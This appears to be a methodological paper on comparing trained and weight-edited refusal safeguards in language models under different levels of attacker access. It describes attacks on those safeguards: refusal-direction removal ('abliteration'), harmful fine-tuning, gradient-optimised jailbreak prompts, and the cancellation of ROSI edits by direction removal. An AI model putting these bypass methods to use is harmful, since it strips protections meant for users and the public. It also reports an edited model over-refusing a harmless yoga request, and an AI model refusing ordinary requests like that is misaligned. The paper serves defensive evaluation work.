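# Attacker access as a confound when comparing trained and weight-edited safety measures in language models

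## Two kinds of safety measure and three levels of access

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Their behaviour depends on their weights, billions of numbers set during training. A model trained only to predict text does not refuse harmful requests, so developers usually add safety measures before they release a chat model. The most familiar effect of these measures is refusal, in which the model declines a request instead of answering it.

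Developers put these measures into the weights in two ways. A trained measure comes from gradient training on examples. The developer supplies requests together with the wanted answers, and an algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the error. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times until the wanted answers become likely. Refusal training works this way, and so does adversarial training, in which the examples include attacks. For a weight-edited measure, the developer calculates a change to the weights and applies it directly, without training the model on examples of the wanted behaviour. The developer often still needs examples to find where in the model an unwanted trait is located, but doesn't train the model to imitate them.

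Training and weight editing both produce a file of changed weights, and someone choosing between them will want to know which holds up better under attack. That depends heavily on what the attacker can do. One attacker can only type prompts into a hosted service, while another has downloaded the weights and can alter them freely. If a trained measure faced the first attacker and a weight-edited measure faced the second, the difference in access would affect their scores regardless of how the measures were made.

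### Removing a direction

While a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word piece. Unlike the weights, the activations change with every prompt. A chat model has dozens of layers in a fixed order, and each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers read from that total, and the model computes its next word from the final total.

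A list of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Many researchers hold that models represent concepts as directions, sentiment and truth among them: the further the activations lie along the arrow, the more strongly the concept is present. Direction removal deletes the part of the activations that lies along one arrow and leaves the rest alone. For activations $x$ and a direction $r$ of length one, the new activations are

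$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\,r$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Applying the same subtraction to the weights of every part of the model that writes to the residual stream prevents the model from writing along $r$ for any prompt.

A developer can make a weight-edited safety measure by deleting the direction of an unwanted trait from a model's weights. An attacker can use the same operation to delete the refusal direction, whose presence in the activations causes many chat models to refuse, so that the model answers requests it would have refused. Open-weight hobbyists call this attack abliteration.

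The attack on refusal goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, they took the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions as their candidate direction. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones; one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than either alone, because a direction that merely accompanied refusal would not be expected to switch it off and on. Arditi and colleagues also proved that the permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as subtracting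 the direction from the activations while the model runs. For the developer's use of the idea, they cite earlier work that erased concepts from language models on the assumption that concepts are directions.

Their figures for Llama-3 8B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, show how complete the effect can be. They used a refusal score, which is the share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase, and a safety score, which is the share that a separate classifier model labels safe.

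| Llama-3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| After direction removal | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| After fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, here on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It was a slightly stronger attack than direction removal on both scores, but unlike direction removal, it needed a collection of harmful answers to train on. Models edited by direction removal scored within noise of the originals on most general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but all 13 were less accurate on a test of truthfulness about common misconceptions.

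Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that it may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". For comparing safety measures, it is enough that an attacker with access to these models' weights could remove a trained protection with a simple edit.

The two scores in the table also disagree in an instructive way. After direction removal only 1% of answers contained a refusal phrase, yet the classifier still labelled 15% safe, so at least 14% of the answers neither refused nor did harm by the classifier's lights. Some of the edited models' replies to dangerous requests were useless nonsense, and in at least one case a model declined in its first sentence and then complied. Tests of safety measures therefore usually report an attack success rate, the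 share of harmful test requests that a judge scores as answered:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{requests the judge scores as answered}}{\text{all harmful requests tried}}$$

The judge can be a person, a program that looks for phrases, or another language model. A high rate counts against the safety measure.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. The tester observes some attempts and infers the chance of success over a wider population of attempts. Three things define that population: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has, and the conditions the attacker works under, including resources and information. Two rates bear on the same question only if their populations are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues developed this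 argument for attacks by prompt. They set aside attacks on weights and attacks through fine-tuning services, which they say require a different setup. But conditions seem to matter even more for those attacks, because access to the model is the condition that varies most.

### What an attacker can see and what an attacker can change

Security researchers usually sort attackers by how much of a system they can access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe the three common levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets someone send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model.

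They drew up this scheme for auditors. It is less useful for comparing safety measures, because its labels mix what a person can see with what a person can change. For example, a customer may upload training data to a provider, which trains the model and hosts the result. The customer changes the weights without ever seeing them. Sources classify this kind of fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning only among the techniques that need white-box access or a close substitute for it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place fine-tuning on one's own data at the grey-box level and reserve white-box for those who can also rewrite the training objective. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the same customer as having black-box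 access to a fine-tuning interface. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, groups public fine-tuning services with openly available weights as "model control".

The meaning of "white-box" also varies between two reviews that are both titled *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge". In *SoK* (2026), a white-box attacker can read all the weights and gradients but can change only the prompt. The attacker cannot fine-tune the model or use prefilling, which means supplying the first words of the model's answer. In *SoK* (2025), white-box attacks include malicious fine-tuning and direct changes to the weights. A safety measure could therefore be called "robust to white-box attack" without having been tested against changes to the model's weights.

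The remedy is to record an attacker's capabilities and knowledge separately, as NIST's taxonomy does. Applying this separation to safety measures in language models gives three levels of access.

| Level of access | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Outputs; on some services, the probabilities of possible next words | The prompt; on some services, the start of the answer |
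| Fine-tuning | The same, for the model before and after training | The same, plus the training data, and through it the weights, by way of the provider's own training procedure |
| Weight | Outputs, probabilities, activations, gradients and the weights themselves | The prompt, the start of the answer, the training data and method, the activations and the weights |

The second and third levels need separate rows because a provider controls access to the weights at only one of them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that a provider can detect an attack made through its fine-tuning service and revoke the customer's access, whereas a developer who has published weights can do neither. The two levels also allow different attacks. An attacker can fine-tune the model on harmful answers at both levels, if the provider accepts the data, but only someone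 who can alter the activations or weights directly can remove a direction in the way Arditi and colleagues did.

Access can vary within each row, most of all in the first. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a current test for hosted systems, the attacker submits one prompt and sees one response. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the attacker has no more access to the model's internals but may iterate over many queries. NIST adds that services differ in how much users can steer generation and whether the service returns probabilities. A comparison of two measures at "prompt-only access" should fix these details, or at least report them.

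If a tester attacks a protected model with prompts computed from its own gradients, the result belongs under weight access. Such attacks are easy to misclassify because they leave the weights unchanged. An algorithm searches for a string of text that makes a harmful answer more likely, using the model's gradients to decide which pieces of text to alter. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) classes these searches as attacks on the input, which is correct in that only the prompt changes. But the attacker needs gradients to build the prompt, and a hosted service does not ordinarily reveal them. Casper and colleagues mark gradient-based attacks as impossible with black-box access.

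An attacker with prompt-only access can still use a transfer attack, optimising a prompt on another, openly available model and then trying it on the target. Arditi and colleagues note that the evidence on transfer to hosted models is unclear. A measure that fails against prompts optimised using the target model's gradients may therefore still resist prompts transferred from another model, so researchers should report which kind they used.

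Control over the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, is one item in the right-hand column that can greatly change an attack's success rate. Arditi and colleagues ran their weight attack on an established set of 159 harmful requests whose rules require the model's default system prompt. With that prompt in place, the attack succeeded on 22.6% of requests against the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2, an older Meta model. Without it, the rate was 79.9%. The second figure is the relevant one for weight access because anyone who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out. The first applies to an attacker who edits the weights but keeps the system prompt. The gap was specific to the Llama-2 family. On a Qwen model of similar size, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the attack succeeded on 79.2% of requests with the model's system prompt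 and 74.8% without it.

An attacker at any of the three levels of access may also know about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, and an attacker with only a prompt window can mount one after reading the developer's publications. In the threat model of *NeST* (2026), a trained measure that tunes selected neurons, the attacker may know that the measure is in place and understand its general design, but has no access to weights, gradients, activations or training. If a tester uses an informed attacker against one measure and an uninformed attacker against another, the comparison is unequal even when both attackers have the same access.

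### When access is a confound

An attacker's access can make a large difference to how well a safety measure appears to work. Che and colleagues tested eight ways of training a model to lose hazardous knowledge of biology, and scored each by the model's accuracy on questions about that knowledge. The method they rated best overall reduced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26. The most effective prompt attack raised it only to 0.28, but the most effective tampering attack, which changes activations or weights, raised it to 0.66. Someone who tested only prompts would therefore think the measure nearly perfect, even though tampering undoes almost all of its effect. Che and colleagues also conclude that a search over prompts can only establish a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, since nobody can try every prompt.

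Published tests differ widely in the attackers they use. The *NeST* threat model excludes stronger attackers, which is reasonable for a measure intended for hosted models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* limits its attackers to sending prompts, although all seven of its models have openly available weights. The stated reason is that such models also run behind hosted services, which is true, but the results provide little evidence about attackers who download a model. Che and colleagues report that Meta's testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 also did not include tampering attacks. By contrast, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering threats. They built a common test because differences in data, metrics and attack configuration had made defences hard to compare.

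If one safety measure's attack success rate comes from a prompt test and another's comes from a tampering test, attacker access confounds the comparison. A confound is a factor that affects the outcome and differs between the groups being compared, so its effect can be mistaken for a difference between the groups. Here the outcome is the attack success rate, the groups are trained and weight-edited measures, and the factor is access.

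An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose that a trained measure and a weight-edited measure are equally robust, each failing in 10% of prompt attacks and 80% of attacks on the weights. Testers mostly use prompts against the trained measure but mostly attack the weights when testing the edited one.

| | Share of attempts by prompt (10% succeed) | Share of attempts on the weights (80% succeed) | Pooled attack success rate |
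|---|---|---|---|
| Trained measure | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17% |
| Weight-edited measure | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 80% = 66% |

The choice of attackers accounts for the whole difference of 49 percentage points, which makes the edited measure appear almost four times as likely to fail as the trained one. If the two mixes of attackers were swapped, the trained measure would appear worse by the same amount.

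More data would not help. With a thousand attempts on each measure, the pooled rates would be accurate to within about three percentage points, and a significance test would strongly indicate a difference between the measures that does not exist. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point with a drug trial in which the researchers compare three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison, because the two rates cover different lengths of time. Comparing the measures at the same level of access does solve the problem. Both invented measures score 10% among attempts by prompt and 80% among attempts on the weights.

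The two measures do not always tie within each level of access, and the better one can differ between levels. Suppose instead that the trained measure fails in 10% of attempts by prompt and 85% of attempts on the weights, while the edited one fails in 20% and 60%. The trained measure is then better for a hosted model, and the edited one is better for a model whose weights are public. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the kind of measure depends on the level of access. The interaction comes from the measures themselves and remains when both face the same mix of attackers. If a tester pools the results, which measure wins depends on the mix the tester chose.

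In published results the two problems can look identical. If the trained measure does better in a prompt test and the edited measure does better in a tampering test, the ranking may really reverse between the two tests, or the results may come from two studies with different models, requests and judges. The invented cases are easy to tell apart only because they include all four failure rates. Most published comparisons omit at least one of these rates, which cannot be inferred from the others.

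## Putting a trained and an edited measure on an equal footing

A tester who wants all four failure rates must first build two protected models, one trained and one edited, that differ as little as possible except in how they were protected. This is difficult because some methods make a model lose much of its general knowledge and some make it refuse more harmless requests, so the two models can differ greatly before anyone attacks them. These side effects come from what each method optimises or calculates.

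In the formulas, $\theta$ stands for a model's weights, $x$ for a harmful request, $y^+$ for a refusal and $y^-$ for a harmful answer. The model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training, the simplest trained measure, minimises this loss, averaged over the examples:

$$L_{\text{refuse}} = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

A refusal with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes only 0.11.

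Preference optimisation uses the harmful answer as well. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting weights, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal becomes twice as likely and the harmful answer half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 for $\beta = 1$. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe these two approaches as standard safety alignment.

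Both losses depend only on the text that the model produces. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that harmful content stays within reach once an attacker gets past the refusal, and they train on the model's activations instead. Their technique, representation rerouting, runs a frozen original and the model in training on the same text. Writing $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ for the two sets of activations, the loss is

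$$L_{\text{RR}} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_0(x_s), h_\theta(x_s))\big) + c_r \,\lVert h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r) \rVert$$

Here $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is text on which the model should behave as before. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their old direction, and the second keeps the activations for $x_r$ close to what they were. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls to half its starting value while $c_r$ rises from zero to that same value.

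Rerouting barely changed Llama-3-8B's score for conversational ability, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, but it raised the share of ordinary user requests that the model refused from 2.2% to 6.2%. Rerouting is a trained measure even though its target is inside the model, because a gradient computed on examples produces the change.

### Training against a simulated attacker

In adversarial training, searching for effective attack prompts at every step is expensive, so several methods simulate the attacker inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into an early part $f_\theta$, which turns text into activations, and a late part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into an answer. The training problem is then

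$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i^+\big), \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon$$

For each request, an inner search finds the disturbance $\delta_i$ that does the most damage without exceeding the size limit $\epsilon$. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) drops the inner search. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), the simulated attacker simply removes the refusal direction $r$ while the model practises refusing:

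$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r + m$$

The extra term $m$ is the average component along $r$ for harmless requests. If $r$ is (1, 0) and that average is 0.5, the activations (3, 4) become (0.5, 4), whereas plain direction removal would give (0, 4). Yu and colleagues added the term because setting the component to zero had noticeably degraded the model in early trials. They think one direction can stand in for many attacks because of an experiment with four kinds of attack prompt on three models. The successful prompts moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and the attacks largely stopped working when the researchers restored the component along it.

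Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then solve

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

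At each step the algorithm copies the weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then applies the gradient of that measure to the original weights, treating the shift caused by the attack as constant. For refusal, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the DPO loss, so training favours weights that still favour refusal after the attack. The retain loss keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

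The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a good deal. In a version that restricts dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's loss. The model learned to obstruct only the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the attacker recovered.

Self-destructive training (SEAM) lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but makes it ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compute two gradients, $g_h$ for the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ for the loss on harmless ones. With their default settings, the objective is roughly

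$$L_{\text{SEAM}} = -\log \ell(y^-) + \ell(y^+) + 0.01 \cos(g_h, g_b)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The first term makes harmful answers less likely and the second makes refusals more likely. The third sets the trap. An attacker who takes one small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_h$, which changes the loss on harmless text by about

$$-\eta\,(g_h \cdot g_b) = -\eta\, \lVert g_h \rVert \lVert g_b \rVert \cos(g_h, g_b)$$

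If the cosine is negative, this quantity is positive, and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. Wang and colleagues tested the design by removing one term at a time. Harmful fine-tuning barely reduced general ability when the cosine term was missing. Without the refusal term, the model scored close to chance before any attack.

### Calculating the change instead

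Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) needs no training steps. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, took 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and found the refusal direction much as Arditi and colleagues had, from the difference between the average activations:

$$s = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{s} = \frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

ROSI strengthens this direction by changing every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

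$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat{s}\, \bar{w}^{\top}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. Multiplying a column of numbers by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name. The effect is easiest to see on an input $u$ to the matrix:

$$W'u = Wu + \alpha\,(\bar{w} \cdot u)\,\hat{s}$$

The edit keeps the old output and adds a vector along the refusal direction. Because $\bar{w}$ is the average row, $\bar{w} \cdot u$ is the average of the numbers in the old output.

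Suppose $W$ has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 4), so $\bar{w}$ is (1, 2), and let $\hat{s}$ be (0, 1) and $\alpha$ be 0.1. The edit changes the output for the input (1, 1) from (2, 4) to (2, 4.3), which is further along the refusal direction. It changes the output for (−1, −1) from (−2, −4) to (−2, −4.3), which is further in the opposite direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues expect the edit to push towards refusal for an average input. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, so the case for ROSI depends on measured refusal rates.

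Those rates rose on all nine aligned chat models they tested. They gave each model 550 harmful instructions and counted the answers that a separate classifier judged safe, a slightly broader category than refusals. To check for over-refusal, they counted how many of 512 harmless instructions each model still followed. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects.

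| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests followed (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 61.6 → 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 46.0 → 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 45.8 → 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 68.0 → 67.6 |

No model lost more than 0.6 points on MMLU, but the two smallest models in the table refused more harmless requests along with more harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B had little room to improve, so its small side effects are weaker evidence about ROSI than Yi's are.

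A second design edits only part of the model. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, first estimate which components contribute most to refusal for a category of harm, such as crime or hate. They mark the corresponding weights, usually under 5% of the total. They then train two copies of the model in which only the marked weights can change. One copy, $\theta^+$, learns to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and the other, $\theta^-$, learns to begin with compliance. The protected model is the original plus a multiple of the difference:

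$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

On Llama-3.2-3B, the edit for crime raised the refusal rate from 25.4% to 80.4% on crime-related requests and from 0.6% to 1.8% on harmless ones. MMLU accuracy fell from 61.7% to 55.7%, the largest drop reported. The results come from a single run of each experiment.

### Measures that belong partly to both kinds

The circuit-restricted edit ends in a subtraction, but its inputs come from gradient training on sample refusals. If $\theta^-$ had stayed at $\theta_0$ and $\alpha$ were 1, then $\theta'$ would equal $\theta^+$, the result of ordinary refusal training confined to a few weights. If the definition of editing excludes training on the desired behaviour, this method is a hybrid of training and editing. A tester who uses it as the edited measure may be comparing two forms of refusal training.

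ROSI meets the definition, although its developers do some optimisation when they choose a layer on validation data and set $\alpha$. Choosing a couple of settings seems different enough from adjusting billions of weights. The more serious complication is that ROSI amplifies a direction that earlier safety training created. For models whose makers had trained refusal away, Abu Shairah and colleagues had to bring refusal back with a system prompt before they could extract a useful direction.

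A comparison on an aligned chat model therefore tests more training against an edit, with both added to the same earlier training. It can show which addition works better, but not how an edit would perform without that earlier training.

The dependence also has a consequence for attacks. Removing the direction $\hat{s}$ from a matrix multiplies it by $I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^{\top}$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Since $(I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^{\top})\hat{s} = 0$,

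$$(I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^{\top})(W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}) = (I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^{\top})\,W$$

The result is the same with or without ROSI, however large $\alpha$ is. In practice an attacker has to estimate the direction, so the cancellation won't be perfect. Still, an edit that relies on one direction shares the main weakness of the training that produced that direction.

ReFAT is the opposite kind of mixture, in which training uses direction removal as a simulated attack. It counts as trained because the removal is temporary and gradient descent makes the permanent change. For each measure, a tester should record which steps used gradients and on what examples, since this description matters more than the classification.

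### Matching the models before the attack

Most of these methods have a setting that makes the protection stronger or weaker, and matching depends on it.

| Measure | Kind | Settings that change its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and DPO | Trained | Number of training steps; for DPO also $\beta$ |
| Representation rerouting | Trained | Balance of $c_s$ and $c_r$; number of steps |
| Latent adversarial training | Trained | Size limit $\epsilon$ |
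| ReFAT | Trained | Number of steps |
| TAR | Trained | Balance of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$; length of the simulated attack |
| SEAM | Trained | Weights on the refusal and cosine terms |
| ROSI | Edited | $\alpha$ |
| Circuit-restricted editing | Hybrid | $\alpha$; share of weights marked |

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Start both measures from the same checkpoint, meaning the same file of weights, and keep an untouched copy as a third model in every test.
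2. Build each measure at several strengths and record how often each version refuses harmful requests without any attack. Use the same requests and the same judge for all of them.
3. Record how often each version refuses harmless requests, including harmless requests that sound dangerous.
4. Record general capability on the same tests, run in the same way.
5. Pick the pair of versions that agree on all three measurements within margins fixed in advance, and state what each cost to make.

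Only then should the attacks begin. If the tester picks the versions after seeing attack results, the choice of strength can favour one side.

Zou and colleagues did part of this when they compared rerouting with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and stops harmful answers. They adjusted the probe's threshold until it wrongly stopped about as many ordinary requests as rerouting did. On Llama-3-8B, both rates were 6.2%, compared with 2.2% for the untouched model. A difference in attack results between the two is therefore unlikely to come from one being more cautious with all requests.

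Refusal rates alone are a poor guide. In the experiments by Kasliwal and colleagues on Llama-3.2-3B, an older method that edits weights throughout the model refused 80.8% of crime requests, and the circuit-restricted edit refused 80.4%. But the older method also refused 37.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.8% for the circuit-restricted edit. Averages over categories can also mislead. On Gemma-3-4B, the edit for crime brought refusal in its own category to 88.2%, while the edit for unqualified legal advice reached only 24.4%. Two measures with equal overall refusal rates may protect against different things, so the tester should match them within categories where possible.

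The harmless requests used to match the two measures should also be absent from the training data of both. XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, is a common test of over-refusal, and Wang and colleagues used it to test SEAM. But Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the data that trains a model with rerouting to behave normally. If a tester matched SEAM and rerouting on XSTest, rerouting would look less prone to over-refusal than it is, and the tester might then set it too strong.

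What counts as a close enough match in over-refusal depends partly on the number of harmless requests tested. With 512 requests and a refusal rate near 2%, the 95% margin on the difference between two models is about 1.7 percentage points, treating the two samples as independent. With 5,000 requests, it is about half a point. A tester who wants to match over-refusal to within one point therefore needs far more than 512 requests.

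With one setting per measure, a tester can usually match one quantity exactly but can't control the other two. Sometimes no pair of versions matches on all three. The tester should then report robustness at each strength, along with the over-refusal and capability loss at that strength, without calling either measure better.

### Two attempts at a comparison

Yi-6B originally refuses 81.3% of harmful requests, and with ROSI it refuses 99.5%. If a rival trained measure left the refusal rate at 81.3%, then before any attack the edited model would answer 0.5% of harmful requests and the trained model 18.7%. The edited model would therefore be 18.2 points ahead even after an attack that had no effect.

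Subtracting the starting rates doesn't fix this. If a strong attack brings both models to 60%, the rise is 59.5 points for the edited model and 41.3 for the trained one. The edited model looks less robust, although an attacker gets the same number of answers from each. A fair test would either lower $\alpha$ or train the rival further until the refusal rates match. A rival matched to ROSI at full strength would also have to refuse about 2.3% of harmless requests and score about 61.1% on MMLU.

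Llama-3.1-8B has published results for both trained and edited measures. Kuo and colleagues trained the chat model with TAR and SEAM, and Abu Shairah and colleagues edited the same model with ROSI. Both groups measured 68.0% on MMLU for the unmodified model, which suggests that at least their MMLU scores are comparable.

| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 68.0 | 0.4 (ROSI study), 0.1 (Kuo and colleagues) |
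| With ROSI | 67.6 | 0.4 |
| With SEAM | 63.0 | 2.6 |
| With TAR | 47.4 | 2.4 |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the untouched model is 43 points above chance. ROSI keeps 99% of that margin, SEAM 88% and TAR 52%.

The models also differ in how often they answer harmful requests without an attack. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the untouched model answered 7%, the SEAM model 1% and the TAR model 29%. On two other sets, TAR did slightly better than the untouched model. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured ROSI's refusal rate with different requests and a different judge, so their results don't show whether ROSI matches SEAM or TAR.

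An attack success rate cannot rank models that are this far apart, because it combines two things:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{share of refusals bypassed} \times \text{share of resulting answers that count as harmful}$$

Suppose an attack bypasses refusal on 60% of requests to one model, and 90% of the resulting answers are good enough to count as successes. The attack's success rate is 54%. On a second model, the attack bypasses refusal on 80% of requests, but the model has lost so much ability that only half the answers count, so the success rate is 40%. The second model appears safer even though its refusals are easier to bypass. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which a developer overwrites the weights with noise and the model can no longer give harmful or useful answers.

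Kuo and colleagues found TAR more resistant than SEAM under attack and suggest that TAR's objective suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly. That may be right, but their TAR model scored 15.6 points lower on MMLU, so its harmful answers may just have been worse. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. TAR's 29% on HarmBench is some evidence that lost ability does not explain the whole result, because the model could still produce answers the judge called harmful.

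If one of two unmatched models is more capable, refuses no more harmless requests, and has a lower attack success rate, the mismatch worked against it and matching would probably widen its lead. A developer could prefer that model without knowing the exact size of its advantage. If one model is more robust and the other is more capable, the choice depends on how much capability the developer is willing to give up for robustness, which a robustness test can't determine.

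The side effects in the table apply to particular models, not to the methods in general. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM lowered an older Llama model's MMLU score only slightly, from 45.8% to 45.0%, and reduced its wrong refusals on XSTest from 24% to 16%. When Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM, it lowered the MMLU score by five points and raised wrong refusals. They used a newer model, different training data and 2,000 training steps instead of 500, and they counted refusals on easier requests. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Before testing someone else's measure, a tester should try to reproduce its published side effects on its original model. Otherwise, the measure may do worse than a well-implemented alternative only because it was reproduced poorly.

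The data and computation needed to produce each measure are the only quantities that should be reported but not equalised, since needing less of them is a real advantage of editing. ROSI needs 50 pairs of requests and a search over a layer and a strength. SEAM, as originally built, needs 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, a refusal from another model for each request, and 4,000 harmless examples. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR for 750 steps with 4 to 16 simulated attack steps inside each, or 3,000 to 12,000 simulated steps even with one attack at a time. The effort spent on tuning should be equal. If the tester tries thirty strengths of one measure and three of the other, they have more chances to find a good compromise between refusal and capability for the first.

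## Testing against attackers who can only send prompts

A tester with a matched pair of models can start with a prompt-only test. It estimates how often an attacker who can only send inputs, such as a customer of a hosted service, gets a harmful answer. The estimate depends on the harmful requests, the wording of the prompts, the number of tries and the judge, so the tester has to keep all four the same for the trained and the edited model.

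A model's measured safety can depend heavily on which requests are used to test it and which classifier judges its answers. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI to an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose makers had trained it not to refuse. On one set of 550 harmful instructions, a classifier judged all of the edited model's answers safe. On HarmBench, a different classifier judged 47.2% of its answers harmful. The figure was 82.3% on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts, which wrap harmful requests in text meant to get them past the model's refusal.

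The number of tries matters because an attacker can keep going after a refusal. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each try against a safety measure independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 10%, at least one of eight tries succeeds 57% of the time. But tries at the same request are rarely independent. Suppose another measure always fails on one request in ten and never fails on the rest. The attacker's success rate against it is 10% after one try and still 10% after eight. The two measures tie in a single-try test, although an attacker who keeps trying would succeed far more often against the one that fails at random. Testers should therefore report the success rate at several numbers of tries.

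Fixed lists of prompts are easy to run and reproduce, but they can favour trained measures. If the training examples included similar prompts, the model may have learned to handle those and little else. ROSI has less opportunity to do this because it uses only 50 pairs of requests. An adaptive attacker avoids this problem by changing its prompts in response to the model's outputs, as long as the tester adapts the attack to each model separately and gives each the same budget. If the attacker developed its prompts on the trained model and then tried the best ones on the edited model, the edited model would face only a transfer attack.

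### ROSI on fixed prompts

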